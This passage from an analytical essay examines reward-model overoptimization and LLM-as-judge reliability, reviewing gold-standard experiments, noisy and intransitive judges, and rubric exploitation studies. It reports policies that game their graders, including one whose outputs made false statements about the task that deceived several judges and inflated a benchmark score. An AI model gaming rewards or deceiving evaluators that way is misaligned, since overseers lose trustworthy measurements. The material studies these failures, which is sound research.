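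Whether a reference can be rescaled harmlessly is a separate question from how much truth is claimed for it. When Neth writes of how much realism a condition requires, he means how much structure the utility function must have. Someone could hold that states have only an order and that this order is an objective fact. Someone else could use every decimal place of a judge's score and claim only that the judge produced it. A relativized definition gives up the claim of truth but does not limit how much structure the reference may have.

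Neth keeps that claim. He presents the function as a complex value, the thing "we care about", and his reasons for expecting the balance conditions to hold depend on this. He defends Minimal Balance by comparing features to people bargaining over a fixed budget, where a good settlement would not leave all the unrepresented parties with nothing. He defends Actual Balance by suggesting that the world is already fairly well-rounded and that there is some reason for the way things are. Neither defense carries over to an arbitrary judge. The first does not because the best answer under a hastily written rubric may be badly lopsided. The second resembles the argument of Marklund and colleagues, which does not carry over either.

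A developer with a named judge can test the condition instead of arguing for it. She can produce outputs that minimize some quality missing from the proxy and check whether the judge scores them below the baseline policy's outputs. She can only test a sample, while Actual Balance concerns every feasible state of that kind, but she couldn't run even this limited test with a utility function too complicated to write down.

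### Noisy scores

A function assigns one value to each state, but a language model judge may score the same answer differently on different occasions. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small OpenAI models score answers to 29 questions 50 times each. Repeated scoring of the same answers accounted for 44.7 percent of the total variance in scores. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most reliable judge on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chat answers, gave the same verdict across all three runs in only 61.3 percent of cases.

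The usual remedy is to define the reference as the judge's average score over many runs. With the variances from *The Coin Flip Judge?*, averaging ten independent scores would cut the noise to about 7 percent of the total variance. The definition also has to specify the judge's settings, including the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that temperature accounted for between 38 and 100 percent of the variation between repeats, depending on the judge.

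According to the same audit, repetition only makes a biased estimate more precise, since each judge errs in its own direction. This is a serious defect on a realist definition, but a relativized definition treats a steady bias as part of the reference, so averaging reveals the reference more exactly. A judge that marks every essay five points too low still ranks them correctly, so this bias doesn't affect Actual Balance on either definition. But not all the bias in the audit was of this kind, because subtracting each judge's average severity reduced the judges' shortfall without eliminating it.

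Noise matters most for decisions during training. One remedy Neth considers is to stop optimizing as soon as utility begins to fall. For this, the reference only has to indicate whether the latest change made things better or worse. But near the peak, where the developer must decide whether to stop, successive policies differ least in utility, so a noisy judge is most likely to get the direction wrong.

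### Preferences that run in a circle

Many judges compare outputs in pairs instead of scoring each one. Their preferences can then be intransitive, as when a judge prefers the first output to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. No utility function can represent such preferences, because the first output would need a higher value than itself.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often a judge's preferences are intransitive on AlpacaEval, a set of varied instructions. They compared the answers of three models at a time. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on about 4 to 8 percent of instructions, depending on the models, and those of the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo were intransitive on 21 to 23 percent. When they showed GPT-4-Turbo each pair of answers in both orders and averaged its preferences over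 all instructions, they found no cycles among the models. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found less intransitivity with a stronger judge, and a negligible amount when the judge scored each output separately.

Cycles in the judge's preferences affect the three conditions differently. If each of three outcomes loses to another, none of them is best. Minimal Balance then holds trivially, and its conclusion that optimization does not reach a best state is of no use to a developer. Compactness requires a numerical function from the start, which rules out cycles. Actual Balance still works, because it involves only comparisons with the starting state. If the judge prefers the starting state to every outcome in which some omitted feature is at its minimum, the judge also prefers it to the outcome of optimizing the proxy, even if there are cycles elsewhere.

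Finding the best point in a training run is harder because it requires comparing many policies with one another. A common shortcut is to rank them by how often they beat one fixed opponent. Xu and colleagues found that the ranking of models changed with the choice of opponent, even though there were no outright cycles between models. A peak found this way may therefore depend partly on which opponent was chosen.

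### Outcomes the reference does not cover

A panel of people may have no settled opinion about outcomes unlike any they have seen. A reward model scores any text, but the score may mean little. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) assumes that a learned reward model approximates the true reward only on typical responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds that optimization can favor outputs that were rare or absent in the preference data, as it did with the rare third output in the three-output example.

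Both papers discuss gaps in the proxy, but a reference can have the same gaps. They are likely to occur where the reference matters most, because optimizing the proxy pushes every omitted feature to an extreme. A researcher who uses a reward model as the reference will always get an evaluation of these extreme outcomes, and can accurately report it as that model's evaluation. If the reference is a panel that has no opinion about such outcomes, Actual Balance is neither true nor false.

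A panel with gaps can sometimes determine whether the agent has failed from an earlier point on its route. Suppose the panel values x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty, the agent starts from (3, 3), and the panel has no opinion about worlds with beauty below 1. The last state it can score has happiness of about 4.17 and beauty of 1, and the total of 5.17 is already below the initial 6. If the panel instead had no opinion about worlds with beauty below 2, the last state it could score would be (4, 2), which ties with the start.

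## Experiments that stipulate a gold standard

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, published in 2022 by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI, examines how far developers can optimize a learned reward model before the results get worse. Measuring this with people would have been very expensive, because the effects are small and fitting a curve takes many measurements. Unlike a panel of people, a reward model can score hundreds of thousands of outputs without missing any. The researchers therefore used a large reward model in place of people and called it the gold standard.

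### A large model in place of human labelers

The gold model had 6 billion parameters. It scored pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the researchers marked the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They collected 100,000 comparisons and held back a tenth for testing. They then trained proxies, which were smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the preferences. Next they optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. Finally, the gold model scored the outputs.

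In ordinary training, the preferences come from people, and developers can rarely afford to ask them to judge the results at every stage of optimization.

The researchers measured optimization pressure by the KL divergence from the baseline policy. OpenAI explains how to interpret this quantity in a post on measuring Goodhart's law. If someone draws outputs from the baseline until one falls in a chosen subset, and keeps that one, the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the subset's probability. A divergence of 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) is therefore like accepting only outputs that the baseline produces about once in 22,000 draws. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for a thousand draws and 10 nats for 60,000.

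### How the gold score rises and falls

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and shift the gold scores so that the baseline policy averages zero. The average gold score then follows

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial rate at which the gold score rises, and β determines how soon the score starts to fall.

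The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the divergence. Between its peak and its return to zero, each curve shows a Goodhart drop as Karwowski and colleagues define it, but not yet hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it.

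The researchers found both formulas by trying candidates rather than deriving them. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 well. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to the baseline, where it implies an infinitely steep climb. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score, which rose roughly in proportion to d.

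Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score, so the researchers warn against using divergence to compare methods. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score. In their setup, adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though they suspected this depended on their training settings.

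Random error in the proxy, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional variant, cannot explain the fall. If the gold score and the noise are independent and normally distributed, selecting outputs by their proxy score raises the gold score by a fixed share of the rise in the proxy score. That share is the gold variance divided by the total variance, so the gold score never falls. If the gold score and the noise have equal variance, the gold score rises half as much as the proxy score. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant, in which optimization produces outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

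### The size of the proxy and the amount of data

Larger proxies withstood more optimization before the gold score began to fall. With reinforcement learning, the researchers could use a single value of α for proxies of every size, while β fell smoothly as the number of parameters grew. Small changes in β matter because the divergence at which the gold score peaks depends exponentially on α/β. If α/β were 2, for instance, the peak would be at about 7.4 nats, and cutting β by a tenth would move it to about 11.5.

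More preference data also helped, but the trend was less regular. Proxies of every size hardly beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference.

Policy size mattered less than the researchers expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the smaller one and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

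They also worked out what should happen if developers pause to collect fresh labels and train a new proxy. Splitting a distance d into k equal stages, with a new proxy for each, adds β·d·log k to the final gold score, because the logarithm in the formula restarts at each stage. This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same across stages and that the distances add up, and it must fail once the stages become very short.

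### What a claim about people would need

None of these results depends on the gold model scoring answers correctly. If it scored long answers too highly, its labels would favor length and the proxies would learn from those labels, but the fall in the gold score would still measure how badly a proxy reproduces the function behind its training data. A different gold model would give equally valid measurements, though the values of α and β would differ because some functions are easier to learn than others.

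Drawing conclusions about human approval requires an added premise, such as that the gold score estimates what people would say about the same outputs. For that to hold, the gold model must match people's judgments of optimized outputs, not just ordinary ones. There is reason to doubt that it does, because the experiment found that learned preference models become unreliable on optimized outputs, and the gold model is also a learned preference model, taken from earlier work in which OpenAI trained reward models on human choices. Optimization targets the proxy's score, so it will not push outputs toward every error in the gold model. But the proxy was trained on the gold model's labels and has probably copied some of its errors, and a policy that exploits a copied error will raise both scores.

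Another option is to assume, by analogy, that a real reward model relates to people as the small proxies relate to the gold model. This requires people's judgments to be about as easy to copy as the gold model's, but the gold model need not be right about any particular answer. However, the gold model and the proxies are all versions of GPT-3, and the researchers list the correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not carry over. If one GPT-3 model copies another more easily than it copies a person, human approval will start to fall earlier than the curves suggest.

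Human approval can also differ from what people want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* mentions a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. In its post, OpenAI sets this problem aside by assuming access to the true objective.

### How much optimization a dataset supports

The 2022 experiment left open how the best achievable gold score depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a formula and prove it for a simplified model. Each possible response has a gold reward, which they draw independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses eligible. A dataset of M comparisons records which of two responses has the higher reward, and the policy may move at most a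 divergence K from the baseline. The average gain in gold reward then cannot exceed

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K appears in this formula because a policy close to the baseline cannot concentrate on responses the baseline rarely gives. With normally distributed rewards, it can gain at most σ√(2K). The other term comes from the limits of the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are eligible for a given prompt. The comparisons carry no information about the rest, so the policy can do no better than find the best of those 2pM. The largest of N independent normal draws tends to lie about σ√(2 log N) above the average, and this gap grows very slowly with N.

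If every response is eligible for every prompt, increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this second limit by only about 37 percent. Aouad and colleagues also prove that developers can come within a constant factor of the bound by taking about √(2M) responses and comparing every pair, which reveals the full order of those responses. They conclude that developers should let K grow in line with log(pM). A smaller K wastes some of the data, while a larger one risks over-optimizing the proxy. The bound does not predict how far the gold reward will fall if K is too large.

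Aouad and colleagues describe the gold reward as unobserved human preference, but their proof uses only the assumption that it is normally distributed and independent across responses. For their experiments, they stipulated a 70-billion-parameter reward model built on Meta's Llama 3.3 as the gold standard. The proxies were models from Alibaba's open Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward each could reach.

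A linear function of √(log M) accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in these peaks, and for about 95 to 96 percent when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels. Linear functions of M or √M fitted much worse. A linear function of log M fitted nearly as well as one of √(log M), and for the smallest proxy the two fits are too close to distinguish.

The agreement between theory and experiment is a little surprising. In the theory, comparisons give no information about responses outside the dataset, and p has to represent all generalization. The experiments scored new responses to new prompts, where a proxy is useful only because it generalizes. The slow growth with M is therefore better supported as an observed pattern than as a consequence of the proof. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted responses that a fixed model had already produced. They leave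 training a policy and using human preferences to later work.

### Accurate judges that train worse policies

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, repeated the design with judges that give their verdicts in words. To make a gold standard for creative writing, they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story had received more votes. It matched the votes on 79 percent of held-out pairs. They then used this gold judge to label other pairs and trained smaller Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on those labels.

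Half of the smaller judges gave a verdict immediately, and the other half wrote out their reasoning first. Raychev and colleagues used each judge to train policies. At every step, the policy wrote two stories for a prompt, the judge picked one, and training made stories like it more likely. The gold judge compared stories from different stages of training, and the researchers turned its verdicts into Elo ratings, which chess uses to rank players from their game results.

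At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on ordinary stories more often than the judges without reasoning did. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the gold judge gave higher ratings to the policies trained by judges without reasoning. The average advantage at the peak was 126 Elo points, which on the usual chess scale corresponds to winning about two comparisons in three. The uncertainty interval excluded zero in only five of the eight matched comparisons. Accuracy was also a poor guide to policy quality across versions of a single judge. One reasoning judge's accuracy rose from 79.2 percent after 250 training steps to 82.3 percent after 300, but the earlier version trained the better policy.

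The researchers also found an obvious defect in some of the highest-rated stories that optimization produced. In one setting, 94 percent of the stories from the best policy trained with a non-reasoning judge began with the same line. A judge that compares two stories at a time cannot detect repetition across hundreds of them.

Raychev and colleagues do not claim that their gold judge measures good writing. They caution that the gold judge and the proxies were all Qwen3 models trained to judge Reddit stories, and that on unfamiliar stories they may rely on preferences inherited from the original models. The gold judge also gives its verdicts without reasoning, as do the proxies that performed best. Part of those proxies' advantage could therefore come from preferences that they share with the gold judge but that people might not share.

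They present this as a hypothesis and have not tested it. They suggest comparing the gold judge with the original 32-billion-parameter model on human stories and on stories from early and late in training. If the hypothesis is right, the two models should agree more as the stories become less familiar. Their one check with a different reference was inconclusive. A larger Qwen3 model, from the same family as all the other models, preferred the stories from policies trained without reasoning judges in 42 of 80 comparisons.

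Preferences shared by the proxy and the gold judge would not make the ranking relative to the gold judge wrong, but they would make that judge poor at detecting some failures. If both overrate the same kind of story, a policy that learns to write it will score well with both.

### A gold score that kept rising

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a clear case of this. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. It graded answers from 0 to 9 on a wide range of instructions. The training judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, so they chose a gold judge from outside that family to avoid bias. They used the training judges to train three policies, including Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, and compared the training judge's scores with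 the gold judge's on 1,000 new prompts.

When judges gave a score without reasoning, most of the policies eventually got the top score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their gold scores followed the familiar pattern of rising at first and then collapsing. Larger judges delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak, as larger proxies had in 2022. Neither larger judges nor a KL penalty prevented the collapse.

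Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then improved them with reinforcement learning. Policies trained with these judges also approached the top score from their own judge, but this time the gold score went up as well. It rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, which suggests that the policies had found an effective strategy.

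A judge's agreement with the gold judge before training did not predict whether that judge would lead to a collapse. The table shows this agreement on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Collapses |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Collapses |
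| 4B, reasoning, without imitating the gold judge | 85.1 | Collapses |
| 4B, reasoning, after imitating the gold judge | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, after imitating the gold judge | 89.3 | High |
| 8B, as above but with very short reasoning | 79.9 | Collapses |

The two 4B judges differ by less than one point in agreement, yet they led to opposite results. Size also mattered, as a 1.7B reasoning judge did not prevent a decline, although the decline was milder than with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

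In both Liu and colleagues' study and Raychev and colleagues' study, the most successful training judges were the ones that reached verdicts most like the gold judge did. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge did not reason, and neither did the judges that usually did best. Liu and colleagues' gold judge did reason, and the judges that did best had learned to imitate its reasoning. Similarity to the gold judge may therefore matter more than reasoning itself, which would explain why the studies seem to disagree about whether reasoning helps. This is only a plausible reading, because the studies also differ in their tasks, training methods and models.

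Liu and colleagues then read more than a hundred outputs, which they call adversarial, from the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge. In all of them, the policy used the same strategy, which earned high scores without doing the task.

The strategy was hard to block. Liu and colleagues had seen similar outputs in preliminary tests, so the gold judge's instructions already contained rules against them. After reading the new outputs, they revised the instructions several times to target the strategy directly, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

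It also worked on a judge that had played no part in the training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark in which a judge, here OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. On creative writing, the Llama policy beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 89.6 percent of the time, which put it above Gemini 2.5 (85.2 percent) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4 percent). It scored only 39.1 percent on the benchmark's hard prompts. A second Llama policy, which Liu and colleagues trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8 percent on creative writing and 86.2 percent on hard prompts. GPT-4.1 rated this policy's answers well above its own, which scored 78.6 and 60.6 percent.

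GPT-4.1 is a different model from the gold judge and used a different comparison method on different prompts. But both models come from OpenAI and may share weaknesses, so the benchmark is a less independent check than these differences suggest.

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton did not expect Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial variant in their experiment because they thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy. They warned that their formulas might no longer hold once models could do so. The policy that Liu and colleagues studied is small by current standards, and nothing in the experiment indicates that it planned to mislead anyone. Reinforcement learning only had to make high-scoring outputs more frequent, and after enough steps the highest-scoring outputs were of this kind.

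### The standard that the outputs failed

With gpt-oss-120b as the reference, optimization succeeded. The proxy and gold scores both rose, and the gold score did not end below the baseline or an earlier peak. This would not be a failure under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition or Karwowski and colleagues' definition.

The success may even have resulted from how well the training judges imitated the gold judge. In 2022, the gold score fell because the proxies were imperfect copies of the gold model. Optimizing a perfect copy would be the same as optimizing the reference itself, including its mistakes. Laidlaw and colleagues avoided training on their larger reward model for a similar reason.

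Liu and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" in two ways. When they compare judges, they apply it to policies whose gold scores collapse, and they call the reasoning judges more effective. When they discuss the Llama policy's outputs, they describe a "reward-hacking strategy" that works by "deceiving other LLM-judges". The Llama policy is therefore reward hacking only in the second sense.

The second sense needs a standard other than the gold score. Liu and colleagues do not name one, but when they read the outputs, they judged whether each response did what the user asked. One can defend this standard without claiming to know the true value of every response.

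One defense is to treat the researchers' own reading of the outputs as a second reference evaluator. A relativized definition then allows optimization to have succeeded relative to gpt-oss-120b and failed relative to the researchers. But the reading is a rough measurement, because Liu and colleagues report no scores from it, no comparison with outputs from before training, and no check on whether different readers agreed. It supports a judgment that the policy got worse at its task, but not an estimate of how much worse.

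A different defense relies on the gold judge's instructions, which were to grade for precise instruction-following, helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, and not to reward outputs written to win marks. A response that does not do the task fails those criteria whatever score it gets. On this view, the written instructions were the standard, and gpt-oss-120b, which was only a means of applying them, applied them wrongly.

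Part of the gold judge's mistake was factual. The outputs contained false statements about the task, and in the example that Liu and colleagues print, the judge repeats them as true in its written reasoning. Anyone can check those statements against the prompt, so saying that the judge was deceived requires a truth about what the prompt contained, but not about what makes writing good. The only value judgment is that a response should do the task, which the researchers had already written into the rules.

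Someone who defines success as the score gpt-oss-120b gives cannot use this defense. By that definition the policy did very well, and rejecting the score means adopting a new reference. Whether the new reference corrects the old standard or only changes it depends on why the old one had authority.

The realist definition gives the most direct account, that the outputs were bad and both judges failed to detect this. Liu and colleagues' wording is compatible with that account, but their evidence doesn't require it. To find the problem, they needed only to read the outputs and compare them with the prompts. The scores alone would have given them good evidence that reasoning judges prevent reward hacking, and a benchmark result that placed an 8-billion-parameter model among the best in the world at creative writing.

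The recommended remedies include combining several judges and training judges on adversarial outputs. Developers can combine judges without deciding in advance which outputs are bad, but before they can train a judge on adversarial outputs, someone has to read the outputs and decide which ones are adversarial.

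## Training runs checked by a panel of stronger judges

A single gold judge may share weaknesses with the judge that trains the model. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, gpt-oss-120b gave rising scores to answers that no longer did the task. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI try to reduce this risk with a panel of three judges from different developers: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The panel plays no part in training. Mahmoud and colleagues do not treat its verdicts as ground truth, so their measurements are relativized to the panel, though some of their conclusions go further.

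### How the panel measures exploitation

The training runs used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, and questions in medicine and science. Each question has its own rubric, with criteria such as listing at least three symptoms of a condition. During training, the reward is one judge's rubric score. On test questions, the panel and the training judge mark the same answers with the same criteria, weights and grading instructions, so a gap between their scores comes from how they apply the rubric.

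In each subject, they trained one model with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. On answers from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92 percent in both subjects. The strong judge, used here as a proxy, is the same model that Liu and colleagues used as their gold-standard reference.

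A higher score from the training judge can mean that the answers improved or that the model found ways to earn undeserved credit. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues test the model every 25 training steps and look at the criteria it has just begun to satisfy. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge marks it met at one test but marked it unmet at the test before. The exploitation rate is

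(weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria).

Suppose the training judge newly credits four criteria, with weights of 3, 2, 2 and 1. All three panel judges reject the first, two of them reject the second, and all three accept the others. Only a unanimous rejection counts, so the exploitation rate is 3/8, or 37.5 percent. If a majority were enough, the rate would be 5/8, or 62.5 percent.

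Because the rule requires unanimity, Mahmoud and colleagues call their figures lower bounds on the true rate of wrong credits. When the panel is the reference, the formula gives the exact rate, so no bound is needed. Treating the figures as lower bounds on the true rate assumes that the three judges rarely make the same mistake. If each judge wrongly rejected 10 percent of the criteria that an answer met, and their mistakes were independent, all three would reject only 0.1 percent of those criteria, compared with 10 percent if they always made the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic grading, cites a finding that the votes of nine leading AI judges count for only as much as about two independent votes.

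### Results with weak and strong judges

With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same rise as the smaller model when trained on medicine with the weak judge.

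The rate can rise even if the judge makes no more mistakes than before. Suppose the judge wrongly credits 40 new criteria between consecutive tests, and all criteria have equal weight. If the model also learns to meet 60 others, the rate is 40 percent. Later, when the model has learned most of what it can and meets only 20 new ones, the rate is 67 percent. But in the weak-judge runs, the training judge's score also kept rising after the panel's score had leveled off, so wrong credits were accumulating too.

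In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's average score rose from 0.25 before training to 0.38 about halfway through, and was 0.36 near the end. In the science run, it rose from 0.30 to 0.36 and then fell to 0.35. With the panel as the reference, neither run counts as hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because both ended above the baseline. Both runs show a small drop from a peak. They also clearly show the weaker failure, in which the proxy rises by more than the reference. The two rises are comparable because both scores are shares of the same rubric weights.

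Mahmoud and colleagues also classified the 53,447 wrong credits, using explanations that GPT-5.4 wrote. The training judge had accepted an answer that met only part of a compound criterion in 36 percent of cases, something that the answer implied but did not state in 35 percent, and related but imprecise content in 29 percent. The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the three types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

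The grading instructions require every judge to mark a criterion as met only if the answer satisfies all of it, which settles who is right on compound criteria. They are less clear about how explicit a statement must be, so in some of the cases involving implied content, the training judge may have read the rubric more leniently than the panel without misreading it.

### Agreement with human experts

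To check the panel, Mahmoud and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria in each subject. They report macro-F1, which averages a grader's scores on "met" and "unmet" verdicts. Both false and missed verdicts lower the result, and a perfect match scores 100.

| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, the weak training judge | 76.3 | 74.5 |
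| GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Individual panel judges | 79.7 to 80.9 | 79.4 to 81.3 |
| Unanimous panel verdicts | 80.5 | 80.3 |

Mahmoud and colleagues note that the panel judges' agreement with the experts is within the range that other studies report between human graders. But the strong training judge matched the experts about as well as the panel did. The human evidence therefore supports the panel over the weak judge, but gives little reason to prefer it to the strong one. The experts' verdicts also can't be used to tell which side is right when the panel rejects 15 to 28 percent of the strong judge's new credits, because the experts marked answers from older OpenAI models, not from the models in the experiment. Experts would have to mark the disputed criteria themselves to settle this.

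A separate test used HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics. The model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. It lost about a fifth of its gain, although the paper describes the loss as a quarter. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed near that score.

Mahmoud and colleagues say this confirms that the gap between the training judge and the panel reflects a loss in policy quality. The result supports the panel, because HealthBench uses different questions and criteria and its scores peaked at about the same time as the panel's. But HealthBench is another reference, not a direct measure of quality, because GPT-4.1 grades the answers using a rubric. Since the panel also uses rubrics, both checks could miss a fault that rubrics tend to leave out.

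### The same run judged without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for such faults by having the panel judge answers without the rubric. They compared answers to 500 questions from the original model and the medical model trained with the strong judge. The panel reached a majority verdict both with and without the rubric on 432 questions. With the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 373 of these, or 86 percent. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model on 355, or 82 percent. On 304 questions, its preference changed from the trained model to the original when the rubric was removed. The paper's text instead gives the two percentages as 85.8 and 78.4.

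When judging without the rubric, the panel rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and then overall.

| Average rating | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The same training run succeeded relative to the panel with the rubric and failed relative to the panel without it. This resembles the earlier example with references A and B, except that the same three models gave both verdicts. Only their instructions differed, so naming the models is not enough to identify a reference.

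Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the model hacked the rubric, moving away from "the intended target of response quality". Their conclusion depends on treating the ratings made without the rubric as the better guide to that target, because the measurements alone show only that the two references disagree.

Mahmoud and colleagues support their choice by explaining how the rubrics could mislead. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carry 90.2 percent of the rubrics' weight, while those that reward it for avoiding errors or other faults carry 8.6 percent. During training, the share of the first kind that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while its score on the second kind fell slightly. Its answers became nearly three times as long and contained more claims, including more false ones. On HealthBench questions, whose rubrics give 22.5 percent of their weight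 to avoiding faults, the verdicts with and without the rubric agreed 58.5 percent of the time, compared with 27.8 percent on the original questions. They stress that this evidence is correlational.

A defender of the rubrics could accept all of this and still say that the other judges undervalue completeness. The instructions for the "rubric-free" judges also favored one side. They listed conciseness as one of five qualities and required the judges to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is reasonable for medical advice, but it is still a rule for weighing errors against coverage, like one a rubric would contain. The comparison with human experts does not help settle this, because the experts marked individual rubric criteria and did not choose between whole answers.

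The fall in factual correctness is the strongest evidence for Mahmoud and colleagues' conclusion, because whether a medical claim is true doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. But answers that met more of the rubric contained more false claims mainly because they contained more claims. Among answers to the same question, the correlation between the share of the rubric met and the share of claims that were false was close to zero. A longer answer may therefore be more useful to a doctor who can check its claims but worse for a patient who cannot.

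Training with the strong judge gave better results than training with the weak one under each reference evaluator. When GPT-5.4 judged without a rubric, the overall medical rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 after training with the strong one. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31. The strong judge also led to better results on HealthBench. A developer could therefore choose the strong judge without deciding whether either training run improved the model.

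Later papers may leave out the reference evaluator. *RubricArmor* cites the study by Mahmoud and colleagues for the claim that policies satisfy the letter of a rubric while "degrading holistic quality", but doesn't mention the judges that finding relies on. The wording comes almost directly from the study's own summary.

### A fixed bias and a changing policy

*Rubric Dropout* uses GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and a single gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every 20 steps, both judges grade the model's answers to benchmark questions that are not in the training data. The proxy-gold gap is the difference between their average scores. The overclaim fraction is the share of all criteria that the training judge credits and the gold judge rejects. Unlike the exploitation rate, it includes criteria that the training judge has credited from the start.

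At the end of one medical run, for example, the training judge credited 87.7 percent of the criteria and the gold judge credited 48.7 percent, a gap of 39 percentage points. The overclaim fraction was larger than the gap, at 41.5 percent, because the gold judge credited some criteria that the training judge had rejected, amounting to 2.5 percent of all criteria.

During that run, the benchmark score from the gold judge peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and averaged 28.2 percent over the last 200 steps, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 percent. The remedy in the paper's title is to leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that the model is not always rewarded for meeting the same criteria. Leaving out about half raised the gold judge's average score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 percent in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 percent in science. It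 also lowered the overclaim fraction in both subjects.

The paper attributes the diverging scores to hacking rather than to bias in the gold judge. It argues that a fixed bias shifts a judge's whole curve by a constant, so it cannot create or remove a divergence over time. This is correct if the bias adds the same amount to every answer's score, as with a judge that scores every answer five points too low.

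A judge can also have a fixed bias for or against a trait that only some answers have. Suppose a gold judge deducts 10 points from any answer with a bulleted list but otherwise scores quality accurately. During training, the share of answers with lists rises from 20 to 90 percent, and average quality rises from 50 to 53. The average gold score then falls from 48 to 44. If the training judge has no such bias, its score rises and the two scores diverge, even though the answers have improved.

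Conversely, if the gold judge always adds 10 points for a list and quality falls from 50 to 45, the gold score rises from 52 to 54 and hides the decline. In both cases, the judge's rule stays the same, but the share of answers it applies to changes.

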